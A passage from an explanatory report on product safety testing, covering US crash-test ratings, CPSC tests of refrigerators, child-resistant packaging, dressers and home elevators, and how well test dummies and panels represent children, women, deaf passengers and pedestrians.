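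Other parts of the revision are further off. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, which covers 2024 to 2028, listed newer crash-test dummies and an angled frontal crash. In August 2026 the agency proposed delaying its updated crash and overall ratings by two years and a new crash-avoidance rating by one year, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

The same proposal would drop two older tests. One checks whether a side air bag could injure someone sitting too close to it. NHTSA says the test's results are hard to reproduce and have not matched real injuries, which are good reasons to drop any test. The other uses a sharp left-right steering maneuver to check whether a vehicle tips up. It never changed a rollover rating by more than half a star, because about 95% of rollovers happen when a vehicle hits something like a curb or soft ground. NHTSA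 would keep basing the rollover rating on how top-heavy the vehicle is.

### Publicity without a mandate

Supporters of ratings argue that publishing results can improve cars without a mandate, which Gillis calls "regulation by information". Two safety features became common while no federal requirement for either was in force. According to NHTSA, about 6% of vehicles had a forward collision warning system that met its criteria when it added the feature to the program in 2011, and 92% did by 2023. The share with automatic braking before an imminent crash rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models.

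Based on these figures, most cars got the equipment without a mandate. It is unclear how much of the rise came from NHTSA's ratings, because sensors were improving, insurers were rating some of the same systems, and there is no comparison group of similar technologies that nobody rated. Publicity probably contributed, though, since carmakers responded to the 1979 crash results before those other pressures existed.

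The main objection to ratings is that they help only people who can act on them. A buyer who can afford just one car in the showroom gets little from comparing ratings, and people who buy used cars choose from what others bought years earlier. Claybrook points out that companies still sell cars without air bags or antilock brakes in many poorer countries. Publicity can work there too. In Latin America, where safety rules are generally weak, the best-selling Chevrolet Onix went from zero stars to five in less than a decade. But a minimum standard would have protected buyers of every new car, and this improvement helped buyers of one model.

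Ratings also do little for people outside the car, who had no say in which car the driver bought. A 2003 NHTSA study found that frontal collisions between a car and a light truck or van caused almost four times as many deaths in the car as in the other vehicle. A buyer who reads the ratings may choose the heavier vehicle and make the road more dangerous for others.

A rating can, however, lead to a standard by showing that makers can meet a harder test. NHTSA's belted 35 mph test took about 28 years to go from rating to standard. The ratings already credit automatic braking, and a 2024 rule would require a more capable version on all new cars from September 2029. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA has proposed moving that deadline to 2031.

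## Consumer products tested by ordinary people

Crash tests use dummies because nobody can put a live person in the car. For many household products, testers can use real people, and the result is what those people do. With a child-resistant cap, for example, testers don't have to know in advance whether children will twist it, bang it on the floor or bite it.

### From insurers' laboratories to a federal agency

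The engineer William Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories, one of the first outside testers of household goods, in Chicago in 1894. It tested electrical equipment for insurers who paid for fire damage, so it looked for faults that could start fires. Consumer groups later tested products for buyers. Consumers' Research began in 1929, and Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, broke away from it in 1936. Both sold ratings to subscribers, but companies did not have to change products that were rated badly.

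Federal law covered only a few household hazards. In 1967 the President's Committee on Consumer Interests thanked a law seminar at Indiana University for *Product Safety*, a study of household goods, and described the field as "a yet undeveloped but constantly changing legal area". Congress then set up the National Commission on Product Safety, which recommended a permanent agency in 1970. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the agency, the CPSC.

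CPSC gets injury data from hospitals through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), emergency departments have taken part voluntarily for decades, and the coding manual tells them to leave out names, birthdates and addresses. The engineers who studied elevator deaths in 1921 had to piece together the same kind of information from coroners and newspaper clippings. NEISS misses people who never go to an emergency room, and a count of injuries doesn't show how many people used the product safely.

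### Children in a dark playhouse

The refrigerator experiments came before this federal system. ULSE's *Helping to Prevent Child Entrapment in Household Refrigerators* explains that refrigerators once typically had latches, and children who climbed inside to play could suffocate. In August 1956 Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act, which required doors that open easily from the inside. By then government engineers and the manufacturers had agreed on most of the criteria for a release device, but not on how hard a trapped child could be expected to push.

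In their first experiment, in late 1955, researchers had about 60 nursery school children compete to push as hard as they could against the door of a box decorated as a red "Santa Claus chimney", and rewarded them. A significant proportion never pushed with more than 10 pounds of force. Makers would have found it difficult to build a door that opened with such a light push, and a House subcommittee asked for a second experiment, closer to real entrapment. The makers' trade association paid $15,000 toward it.

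The National Bureau of Standards' *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior*, from October 1956, describes a playhouse that researchers built with an interior the size of a refrigerator's, 40 inches high, 25 wide and 18 deep. A Disney cartoon played on a small screen in one wall. When a child went in to watch, an observer shut the door, the cartoon stopped and the playhouse went dark. The observer watched each child through an infrared viewer and opened the door for those who could not get out.

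The researchers tested 201 children, aged from 21 months to almost six years. Each child faced one of six devices, five of which could open the door.

| Device | What opened the door | Children who got out |
|---|---|---|
| Hook latch | An 18-pound push on the door | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Magnet | A 12-pound push on the door | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Glowing ring | A push of 5 to 6 pounds on the ring (8 to 10 pounds in ten tests, by mistake) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
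| Glowing doorknob | A turn, push or pull on the knob | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Magnet with a moving floor | A 12-pound sideways thrust on the floor, or a lighter push on the door | 12 of 16 (75%) |

The makers had supplied the hook latch, the magnet and the ring. The ring needed the least force of the three, so it would have ranked first in a test with a force gauge, but it did worst. Some children pulled it when they should have pushed. In the dark they could make out the manufacturer's name on the ring but not the word "push", because the luminous material didn't extend that far. The doorknob operated the same latch as the ring, but the share of children who got out was four times as large, perhaps because they knew what a doorknob was or because turning, pushing and pulling all worked.

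The children were often strong enough, too. Those who pounded on the door could produce more force than the latch needed, but only for an instant, and sometimes the hook latch opened a fraction of an inch and snapped shut again. The chimney test had measured how hard children could push when an adult urged them on, so it could not have shown that a frightened child pounds, pushes on the wrong wall or does nothing.

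The playhouse test also had flaws. A few children sat quietly for up to 15 minutes, apparently waiting for the cartoon to come back, and the researchers suspected that this lowered the oldest group's success rate. Most of the children came from the families of Bureau employees, so their parents had much more schooling than most. In the full study, Bain, Faegre and Wyly (1958) found that children whose parents had less schooling escaped more often, so a typical group of American children might have done somewhat better.

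### The 15-pound limit

The standard that followed took effect on October 30, 1958. CPSC's *Standard for Devices to Permit the Opening of Household Refrigerator Doors* (2015) gives its current text, which allows both designs the researchers had judged most practical. The door must open with either a push of no more than 15 pounds anywhere along the latch edge or a light turn of a knob that looks like an ordinary doorknob.

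To check a refrigerator against this standard, a tester applies a gauge at the top, middle and bottom of the door, without involving any children. The release must also work with the power off and after 300,000 openings, about 20 years of use at 40 a day. The standard represents the children's behavior as a number and a shape. This makes the test cheap and repeatable, but its validity depends on how well 15 pounds represents the force a trapped child can exert.

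A child who can open a 15-pound door is fairly strong. The two push doors in the playhouse took 12 and 18 pounds to open. If success fell steadily between those forces, about 47% of the children would have opened a 15-pound door. That estimate is rough because the 18-pound latch also needed a longer push. The sixth device, a floor that recorded sideways force but could not open the door, gives a similar result. Of the 31 children who stood on it, 14 ever reached 15 pounds, including only 3 of the 15 two- and three-year-olds. None of the seven children under 31 months who faced the 12-pound door got out.

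A refrigerator that only just met the standard would therefore have trapped most two-year-olds. Fifteen pounds looks like a compromise between how hard children could push and what manufacturers thought they could build, although manufacturers are free to make doors that open more easily. The standard also applies only to refrigerators made after it took effect, and only in their normal operating position. An old refrigerator with a latch could stay in a basement for decades, and the standard doesn't cover a newer one lying on its back at a dump.

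### Was the experiment acceptable?

The researchers had qualms too. They wrote that they would not have considered "testing children under fear-invoking conditions" were it not for how they expected to use the results. A child psychiatrist advised them that a brief stay in a small dark place would not be harmful. They decided to let no child cry for more than three minutes, and none cried that long.

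Even so, the preliminary report lists 63 children as very upset in the playhouse and another 15 as panicky. According to the published abstract, which Blattman quotes on his blog, a third of the children came out calm, about half were upset but easy to comfort, and 11% needed some help to calm down. Bertram (2008), in *Research ethics*, doubted that a modern university ethics committee would approve the study.

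He is probably right. Parents volunteered their children after reading a letter that explained the study "in broad terms", and they waited in another room while an adult tricked the child into a box. The case for the experiment is that children were dying and the friendlier chimney test had missed much of what mattered. A lit playhouse with a parent in view might have exposed the problem with the ring with less distress to the children, but it would have shown much less about which children freeze when frightened.

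### Four-year-olds and pill bottles

Children have remained part of the test for medicine packaging. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act, as quoted in the Federal Register (1995), calls for packages that are "significantly difficult for children under five years of age to open".

CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) specifies almost every step of the test. The tester sees children aged 42 to 51 months in pairs, somewhere familiar such as their nursery school. The tester gives each child an identical package and asks them to open it, but may not call the test a game or offer a reward. The children may stand up, pry at the package, bang it and watch each other.

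If either child has not opened their package after five minutes, the tester opens another one at normal speed, without explaining how. If a child hasn't tried using their teeth, the tester tells both children that they may. The children then get another five minutes. The demonstration makes the test more like a home where a child has watched a parent take a pill. At the end, the tester warns any children who were told they could use their teeth not to put such things in their mouths again.

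At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must still have failed after the full ten. In a test with 200 children, at most 30 can open it in the first five minutes and at most 40 in total. Testers begin with 50 children and add 50 more at a time only if the result is unclear.

| Children tested so far | Openings in 5 minutes: pass | Openings in 5 minutes: fail | Openings in 10 minutes: pass | Openings in 10 minutes: fail |
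|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Up to 3 | 11 or more | Up to 5 | 15 or more |
| 100 | Up to 10 | 19 or more | Up to 15 | 25 or more |
| 150 | Up to 18 | 26 or more | Up to 25 | 35 or more |
| 200 | Up to 30 | 31 or more | Up to 40 | 41 or more |

The first row looks much stricter than 85%, because it allows only three openings among 50 children, or 6%. The test needs this extra margin because the group is small. If 15% of all children could open a package, about one in 20 groups of 50 would still produce three or fewer openings by luck. Luck plays a somewhat larger part than in this calculation, which treats the children as independent. They aren't quite, since one child can copy the other.

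A package can pass as child-resistant even if 30 of 200 children get into it within five minutes, so child-resistant doesn't mean childproof. The panel also includes no children older than 51 months, although the law covers children up to five, and older four-year-olds are probably better at opening things. The test does take some account of what is in the package. For blister packs and similar packaging, a child counts as a failure only after getting at more than eight pills, or at the number that could seriously harm a 25-pound child if that is fewer.

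### Why the adults got older

Adults who struggle with a child-resistant cap may leave it off or loose, or move the pills to a jar, and then the cap no longer protects children. Packaging World quotes the reasoning behind the 1995 change: "If the caps are easy to use, adults will use them as intended".

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a share *s* of households leave a bottle unsecured, and a share *r* of children can open a secured one. The share of children who could get at the pills is

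*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

If only 5% of children can open a stiff cap, but 30% of households leave it loose, a child could get into the bottle in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5% of cases. If 15% of children can open an easier cap, but 5% of households leave it loose, the figure is about 19%. The easier cap protects more children even though it does worse in the child test.

The original panel of adults aged 18 to 45 poorly predicted whether grandparents would put the cap back on. CPSC explained in the Federal Register (1994) that it had written the old requirements before child-resistant packaging was widespread, without experience of how people used it. The agency proposed changes in October 1990 and adopted them in July 1995. The new panel has 100 adults, half aged 50 to 59 and half aged 60 to 70, and 70% are women.

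Each adult works alone, using only the instructions that come with the package. They have five minutes to open a first package and then one minute to open and properly close an identical one. According to CPSC, at least 90% must succeed. The first package works as practice, which is reasonable for a bottle that someone will open every day.

The panel still leaves out the people who struggle most. Anyone who can't open the test package in five minutes gets two ordinary bottles, and anyone who can't open and close both, with a minute for each, is dropped from the panel. The exclusion is understandable, because these people have trouble with ordinary caps as well as child-resistant ones. But they may have more medicine at home than anyone on the panel, and a strong reason to leave it open. CPSC also exempted products that have to come in metal containers or aerosols from the new panel, so younger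 adults still test those.

### A climbing child as a weight and a pull

Dresser tests, like the refrigerator standard, use a substitute for the child. CPSC's own rule of November 2022 tried to bring in the child's movement. Millar (2022) lists what it covered: several open drawers, the weight of clothes, a tilt to imitate carpet, and the forces of a child climbing or pulling. The first section described how the STURDY law, which the president signed that December, led CPSC to accept a revised ASTM standard instead. Intertek (2023), a testing company, sets out its three stability tests:

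- **Clothes.** The tester loads every drawer with 8.5 pounds per cubic foot and opens them all, and the dresser must stand for 30 seconds.
- **A pull.** With everything open, the tester applies a horizontal force of 10 pounds at the highest handhold, up to 56 inches from the floor, for 10 seconds.
- **A child on carpet.** The tester puts a 0.43-inch block under the rear legs and hangs 60 pounds on whichever drawer is most likely to tip the dresser.

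The new standard is a large improvement on the old test, but it tests separately the conditions that can occur together in a real accident. A child who climbs a dresser may be pulling on it, standing on an open drawer and weighing down a carpet, with clothes in the other drawers.

An imaginary 100-pound dresser has its center of gravity, with the drawers open, 9 inches behind its front feet, so its weight resists tipping with a moment of 100 × 9 = 900 inch-pounds. Clothes weighing 40 pounds, centered 5 inches in front of the feet, produce a tipping moment of 200 inch-pounds. A 10-pound pull at a height of 50 inches produces 500, and a 60-pound child on a drawer front 12 inches beyond the feet produces 720. The dresser withstands any one of these alone, even allowing for the slight tilt from the block, but it falls under the clothes and the child together because they produce 920.

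The number of real dressers that fall into this gap is unknown. CPSC's commissioners disagreed about whether the standard was good enough. Boyle voted to accept it, but acknowledged in *Statement on Mandatory Safety Standards for Clothing Storage Units* that people of good will could decide otherwise. She credited the agency's staff with the tests for carpet and open drawers, though the older test had also opened the drawers, with nothing in them. In the title of a statement that the National Law Review lists, another commissioner, Richard Trumka, called the decision a "grave error" that would increase children's risk of death.

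### Toys and outside laboratories

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint or small magnets that a child could swallow. Until then, makers had mostly vouched for their own products. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required makers and importers of most products for children aged 12 or younger to send samples to a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts, and to certify the product based on the results.

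This *third-party testing* changed who runs the test more than what it measures. Lead testing needs a chemist, because children couldn't detect the lead and could be harmed by it. Other tests imitate how children handle toys. Testers drop, twist and pull a toy, then check whether any piece that comes off fits inside a small cylinder about the size of a young child's throat.

The maker still chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many toys could lose customers. NHTSA avoids this problem in its crash ratings by buying the cars itself. CPSC reduces the risk by being able to withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory, and a maker may use its own laboratory only if it is protected from pressure from the rest of the company. A test of one sample is also weak evidence about a later batch with different paint, so makers have to retest from time to time and whenever they change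 a product in ways that could affect the result.

### CPSC since 2025

All of these rules depend on an agency whose leadership has been in dispute for much of the past two years. In May 2025 President Trump fired three commissioners, including Boyle and Trumka. Earlier on the day the dismissal emails went out, the three had voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, out of CPSC's headquarters. A federal judge reinstated them, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2026, after the Supreme Court let the president remove members of another commission at will. Bicycle Retailer's *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports that the judge closed the case on November 30.

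Two new commissioners gave CPSC a quorum again in September, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes former staff members who fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever. But in October 2026 CPSC publicized a report by its inspector general that credited the leadership with progress on longstanding management problems. Both the former staff and the inspector general could be right, because better management doesn't replace the engineers and investigators who study accidents such as a dresser falling.

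The agency is also trying to rebuild its injury data. It has asked hospitals to send emergency room records, including patients' names, birthdates and addresses, through a private contractor. The Office of Senator Markey wants the agency to stop, and points out that fewer than 1% of NEISS cases lead to follow-up that requires knowing who the patient is. Fuller records might reveal hazards that the present system misses. But if hospitals that object to handing over names stop reporting, CPSC will know less about how people get hurt than it does now.

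## People whom the tests left out

*Representation* is how closely the people a test is designed around match the people the product can hurt. A product can pass the test and still fail someone smaller, older or unable to hear. CPSC corrected one such mismatch when it added older adults to its packaging panels, and there were others in elevator and car tests.

### Children and home elevators

A home elevator usually has two doors at each floor. The outer one, the hoistway door, often looks like a closet door. The inner one travels with the car and may be a folding gate or an accordion door. While the car is parked, a small child can open the outer door, step into the space between the two and pull the outer door shut. If somebody upstairs then calls the car, the interlock, which is meant to keep people from falling down the shaft, locks the outer door. The child can't get out, and the moving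 car can crush them.

A child's safety depends on the width of the gap between the elevator's swinging door and the car gate. Filippone and Koshak trace the history of that gap in the national elevator code in *Solutions Needed to Ensure Children's Safety*. The 1937 edition limited it to 4 inches, and the first code for home elevators, in the 1950s, kept that limit. In 1981 the committee raised the limit to 5 inches for home elevators, apparently without considering measurements of children's bodies that had been available since 1971. Filippone and Koshak also quote figures that the engineer Elliott Stephenson had compiled for balcony railings.

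| Width of opening | Which children can pass through it |
|---|---|
| 4 inches | Almost none aged one or older |
| 5 inches | About half of those aged 13 to 18 months |
| 6 inches | Virtually all under six |

Accordion doors, which arrived in the early 1990s, made the gap harder to measure because their folds have peaks and valleys. CPSC's *Thyssenkrupp Access Corp* (2021), a legal complaint, describes an elevator that left a three-year-old boy with a catastrophic brain injury on Christmas Eve 2010. The gap was about 5 inches to the peak of the folds and 7.5 inches to the valley. According to the complaint, the maker's instructions told the installer to measure to the peak. Filippone and Koshak say the code clearly meant the gap to be measured to the farthest point.

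The industry had known of the hazard for decades. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Elevator Design Hazard That's Been Killing Children for Decades* reports that in 1931 Otis patented an inexpensive guard to fill the gap, and that it warned elevator owners the next year. After an eight-year-old died at a Maine inn in 2001, Otis fitted free guards to about 4,000 elevators. But when Michigan's chief elevator inspector and others on the code's home elevator committee asked for a return to 4 inches, the majority refused. One reason it gave was that "the 5-inch dimension has been in the standard for many years".

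In November 2014 two safety groups and a law firm petitioned CPSC for a mandatory 4-inch limit and a recall of existing elevators. They counted at least 55 child deaths since 1967, including some in apartment and commercial buildings. Two months later ASME began revising its code, and the 2016 edition restored the 4-inch limit and required doors stiff enough that a child could not push them apart.

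CPSC then voted four to one to deny the petition. In its letter, CPSC (2017) said that the new code dealt with the hazard and that almost every state's rules referred to some edition of the code. The agency's hospital data contained 131 cases of people caught in home elevator doors, but not enough detail to tell how any of them had happened.

The decision was defensible for new elevators, but it did nothing for those already in people's homes, because CPSC's procedures let people petition for a rule but not a recall. Families of dead and injured children met Commissioner Elliot Kaye in April 2019 to ask again for a recall. In *Statement Of Commissioner Elliot F. Kaye on the Deadly Hazard* (2019), Kaye called on makers and installers to fix the gaps for free. That August, the agency's acting chair issued a safety alert instead of a recall. The Independent's *Another child crushed by home elevator*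 reported that an insert costing about $100 would close the gap.

CPSC changed course in July 2021 and sued thyssenkrupp Access, which had left the American home elevator business in 2012. The complaint covered at least 16,872 elevators and cited three incidents: the 2010 injury, the death of a two-year-old in 2017 and a 2019 accident that hospitalized a four-year-old.

The company, in TK Access Solutions' *Respondent's Answer to Complaint*, filed under its new name, blamed installation. It said that it had sold components, and that builders and contractors had chosen and fitted the outer doors. It also said that it had told them to follow the code, which allowed a gap of 5 inches at the time, and that it knew of no child trapped where they had done so. In *Declaration of Mauro Carneiro*, the company's president says a guard will not fit if the outer door is within 3 inches of the edge of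 the landing, the old code's other limit. This partly supports the company's account, because if a guard fits in a home, the installer broke that rule. But it also means that a guard can't help a home whose installer followed the old code exactly, even if the gap there is 5 inches.

If CPSC is right about the instructions, an installer could have followed them and still left a gap of more than 7 inches. Bad installation and bad instructions could both have contributed.

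The two sides settled in September 2022. The company agreed to inspect about 16,800 elevators and install guards where needed, all for free. CPSC (2022) states that the settlement is not an admission of any defect. The company had been offering the same service since February 2021. Under its earlier program, begun in 2014, owners paid 75% of the cost of each guard, and the complaint says the company distributed only about 422. That would have been enough for at most about 2.5% of the elevators.

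### Deaf passengers

As Brinkman explains in *Help Is on Its Way*, the elevator code has required a way to call for help since 1955, at first an audible alarm or a telephone. Both relied on sound. By the early 2000s the code also required a light to show that someone had answered. Groups representing deaf people wanted a way to exchange messages, but the U.S. Access Board, which writes federal accessibility guidelines, left it out. Its *36 CFR Parts 1190 and 1191 ADA and ABA Accessibility Guidelines* notes that commenters had not named any available technology that would work in an elevator car, and accepts signals as simple as "lighted jewels".

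A light does little for a deaf passenger if the operator who answers the call hangs up. Brinkman reports that over 90% of calls from elevators don't come from trapped passengers. Children press the button as a prank, and people in a crowded car lean on it. Operators who heard only silence would sometimes hang up and wait for a second call, because they couldn't tell a deaf passenger's silent call from an accidental press.

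In 2015 Andrew Cid submitted a proposal to the International Code Council, which publishes a model building code that states and cities adopt. He was acting for a campaign to give people with hearing or speech loss a usable way to call for help from elevators. His proposal, printed in the council's *IBC — General* (2015), called for a live text and video link from every elevator car. A different rulemaker, an accessibility standards committee, had turned down something similar the year before. Cid's proposal passed after amendments that gave manufacturers more options, and it entered the 2018 building code.

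ASME's elevator committee then wrote its own version with Cid and others representing passengers with hearing and speech loss. Pierce compares the two versions in *Video Communication PER ASME A17.1 2019*.

| | Building code, 2018 | Elevator code, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| In the car | Equipment for a live conversation by text and video | A camera, a screen, and "yes" and "no" buttons |
| At the call center | A camera, and staff who can sign or exchange text | Staff who can see into the car and type messages |
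| What a deaf passenger can communicate | Anything | Answers to the operator's questions |

Pierce, who works for a company that makes elevator phones, calls the building code's version vague and hard to enforce. The elevator code's version is cheaper and solves the problem of silent calls by letting the operator see inside the elevator. It would also help a hearing passenger who has fainted. But a deaf passenger who needs insulin can communicate that only if the operator thinks to ask.

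The elevator code's approach largely prevailed in the 2024 building code, but adoption is uneven. Wisconsin DSPS's *Elevator Text Emergency Communication Requirements* (2026) says that the state's building code has required text communication in new elevators since November 2025, while its elevator code still uses the 2016 edition, which predates the requirement. The University of Missouri faced a similar mismatch and issued a blanket exemption for its buildings, according to University of Missouri System's *Code Determination Number* (2025).

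Cid gave reasons for the change but no count of injuries. An organized group that could describe its own problem won a new requirement in one round of code revision, while the parents of injured toddlers spent years arguing over how many deaths had happened in homes. Cost and timing probably also explain part of the difference, since video links had become cheap by 2015.

### A man of five foot nine

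The standard adult crash dummy represents a *50th percentile male*, meaning that about half of the men its designers measured were shorter and about half were lighter. It stands 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs about 170 pounds. Those measurements are decades old, and the average American man now weighs about 200 pounds.

Federal tests also use a small female dummy, like the one in the passenger seat of the Palisade. She represents a 5th percentile woman, about 4 feet 11 inches and 108 pounds, so roughly 95% of women are taller. Engineers made her largely by shrinking the man. If every dimension shrinks in proportion to height, weight falls with the cube of the ratio:

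170 × (59 ÷ 69)³ ≈ 106 pounds.

A crash-test dummy scaled down from a man can weigh almost exactly as much as a woman, but it still has a man's proportions. A woman's pelvis has a different shape, which affects how a lap belt holds her. Her neck tends to be slimmer and weaker than that of a man the same height, so her head may move differently when another car hits hers from behind.

Early air bags endangered some people unlike the test dummy, which represented an average man. The bags had to stop an unbelted man of that size at 30 mph, so they inflated with great force. IIHS counts more than 290 people killed by frontal air bags in low-speed crashes from 1990 to 2008. Many were children or short adults sitting close to the bag, although most of those killed were unbelted or wore their belts incorrectly. In 2000, NHTSA added a small female dummy and several child dummies to its air bag standard.

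Crashes are more dangerous for women than for men, but how much more is less certain than a widely repeated figure suggests. In 2019 Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia found that belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than belted men in frontal crashes, after adjusting for crash severity, age, height, body mass index and the age of the car. But men and women tend to drive different vehicles. In 2021 the IIHS researchers Brumbelow and Jermakian found that more than 20% of the men in their study had crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than 5% of the women. Men were also more often in the striking vehicle, which is usually the safer one to be in. When the researchers compared only similar frontal crashes, most of the gap in serious injuries disappeared, though women were still about twice as likely to suffer a moderate injury such as a broken bone.

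The gap in deaths between women and men has also narrowed. NHTSA researchers estimated in 2022 that a woman in the front seat was about 18% more likely to die than a man of the same age in a similar crash, for vehicles up to model year 2009. For model years 2010 to 2020, they estimated about 6%, with a wide margin of error. The case for better female crash-test dummies therefore rests more on broken legs and neck injuries than on deaths.

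Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested two car seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, that had protected men and women differently from neck injury in real crashes. Svensson placed dummies of an average woman and an average man in the seats for rear impacts at 16 km/h (about 10 mph). The dummies responded noticeably differently, so a seat's result for the male dummy could not replace its result for the female dummy. Two seats are too few to show how well the female dummy predicts injuries in general. Svensson notes that most car models protect men better from whiplash but some don't, so it would be a mistake to assume that women always fare worse.

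In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation released the design of a new female dummy, the THOR-05F. Engineers based its shape on women's bodies and gave it more than 150 sensors, including many in the legs. Some carmakers have argued that it exaggerates the risk of injury. Before NHTSA can use the dummy in its standards or ratings, it must finish a rule specifying the dummy in detail, as the *Chrysler* ruling on the undefined neck would require. In August 2026 the agency proposed delaying its updated crash ratings, which makes early use of the dummy less likely. According to the podcast episode *America needs fat dummies* (2026), federal tests still relied on the 170-pound male dummy in September 2026.

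The THOR-05F crash-test dummy also represents a 5th percentile woman. It should model a small woman better than the earlier one, which was a scaled-down male dummy, but American tests would still have no dummy that represents an average woman.

### Pedestrians

Drivers killed about 7,300 pedestrians in the United States in 2023. A car's buyer has little selfish reason to pay for a softer hood.

Pedestrian tests use models of separate body parts, because a whole dummy would tumble and land somewhere different each time. The laboratory fires a *headform*, a padded ball with sensors inside, at marked points on the hood and windshield, typically at 40 km/h (25 mph). A light headform represents a child, whose head lands near the front of the hood, and a heavier one represents an adult, whose head lands farther back. A *legform* with a knee joint strikes the bumper, and its sensors measure how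 far the shin bends and the knee ligaments stretch.

The result of the head test depends heavily on the space between the hood and the hard engine parts beneath it. If a head moving at 40 km/h stops evenly over 3 inches, the stopping-distance formula gives a deceleration of about 83 g for 14 milliseconds and a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) of about 850. Over 2 inches, the deceleration is about 124 g for 9 milliseconds and the HIC is about 1,560. The limit is 1,000, so the spot passes with 3 inches of space and fails with 2. A carmaker can create the space by raising the hood or by adding a device that lifts it when sensors detect a person.

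Euro NCAP has published pedestrian results since 1997, and the European Union made pedestrian tests compulsory for new models from October 2005. At first, Euro NCAP gave pedestrian protection its own stars, so a carmaker could advertise five stars for occupant protection even if the car did badly in pedestrian tests. Since 2009, a poor pedestrian score has limited the overall rating. Buyers who want a five-star car therefore have a reason to choose one with a hood that is safer for pedestrians, even if they care only about their own safety.

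The United States voted for a global regulation on pedestrian tests in 2008 but did not propose its own compulsory head test until September 2024. NHTSA published the first American pedestrian test results, for 2027 models, 29 years after Euro NCAP published its first. The headforms and legforms used in both programs cannot represent every injury. A tall pickup may strike an adult in the chest, and many pedestrians are hurt again when they hit the road.

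### Choosing whom to add

Testing with more types of crash dummy costs more money. Suppose a rating program runs three kinds of crash with two people in the front seats. With one type of dummy, it needs three crashes per model. With four types, testing every pairing takes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 crashes, and the program would still have no dummy representing a pregnant woman or a frail 85-year-old man. Computer models of the human body can cover more people cheaply, but their results have to be checked against physical crashes. No program can include everyone, so it needs rules for choosing whom to represent.

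The best kind of person to add to a test is one whose result the present test can't predict. A testing program can check this by trying a few products with both the old dummy and the new one, as Svensson did with the two seats. If the same products pass with both dummies and rank in the same order, the new dummy adds little, however different it looks.

When protecting the most vulnerable person also protects everyone else, a program should test for the most vulnerable person who could realistically be in that situation. A 4-inch gap that keeps out a toddler also keeps out every larger child. CPSC accepted that a few very small newborns could still fit, because newborns can't open doors or walk. Testing for one kind of person isn't enough for air bags, because a bag gentle enough for a short driver may not stop a heavy driver. Those tests need to represent people at both ends of the size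 range.

The cost of the remedy matters as well as the cost of the test. At $100 a guard and two landings per elevator, parts for all 16,800 thyssenkrupp elevators would have cost about $3.4 million. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it evaluates its own rules. By that measure, the guards would have been worth buying to save the one child who died, even if inspection and labor had tripled the cost.

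People who can't refuse the risk, such as toddlers and pedestrians, deserve extra weight in testing because neither ratings nor sales will protect them. Drivers at least have the chance to read crash ratings, even if they ignore them.

A lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that a group is safe, especially when the records don't say what happened, as in CPSC's 131 elevator cases. But a committee that acted on every imaginable harm would never finish. It can reasonably ask for a demonstration of how the product fails the person, such as an operator hanging up on a silent call or a child closing the door on a mock-up of the gap.

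Finally, a program has to decide what to do about products already in use. The 2016 elevator code came 35 years after the committee widened the gap, and home elevators last for decades. Besides the thyssenkrupp settlement, three other makers recalled about 69,000 home elevators in January 2022, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups Welcome CPSC Actions to Keep Children Safe* (2022). A guard on the existing door mattered more to the children in those homes than a better rule for new elevators.

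## Whether a test score predicts harm in use

The average car's predicted risk of serious injury in NHTSA's frontal rating test fell from above 50% in 1980 to below 20% by 1993, according to GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995). Those percentages come from instruments in a dummy. Whether real drivers' risk fell nearly as much depends on the test's validity. Researchers, including some who worked for the organizations that ran the tests, have argued about that since the program's first years.

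### Two cars in one crash

Deaths per registered car are a poor check on a crash-test score because they mostly reflect who drives which car. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), among models from 1985–87, the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths per million registered cars each year and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. Differences in how well the two cars protected people in the same crash are very unlikely to explain all of that ninefold gap. Even after an adjustment for car size and drivers' age and sex, the Chevrolet Nova had 95% of the deaths expected and the four-door Toyota Corolla only 70%, although they were essentially the same car.

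Kahane worked for NHTSA, which runs the test, and Congress had ordered the agency to find out whether the ratings were valid. To avoid confusing differences between cars with differences between their drivers, he looked at head-on collisions between two cars. NHTSA's records contained 396 fatal collisions of this kind in which both drivers wore seat belts and the agency had tested both models or nearly identical ones.

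Whether a driver in such a crash was drunk or careful hardly affects who survives once the cars collide. Both cars are on the same road and in the same collision, so the main remaining differences are the cars' crashworthiness and weights and the drivers' age and sex. Kahane used formulas based on other crashes to predict how many drivers would die given weight, age and sex, then compared the prediction with the actual deaths.

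In 125 of the crashes, one car had recorded more than 56 g in the driver dummy's chest and the other had recorded 56 g or less.

| Chest reading in the test | Drivers who died | Deaths expected |
|---|---|---|
| More than 56 g | 80 | 68.2 |
| 56 g or less | 74 | 77.6 |

The reduction in risk for the better-scoring cars is

1 − (74 ÷ 77.6) ÷ (80 ÷ 68.2) ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

Without the adjustment, the effect would be only 1 − 74 ÷ 80 = 7.5%, so more than half of it comes from the formulas. The adjustment makes sense, because a lighter car changes speed more in a head-on crash and older people are more likely to die in one. But the result depends on how accurate the formulas are.

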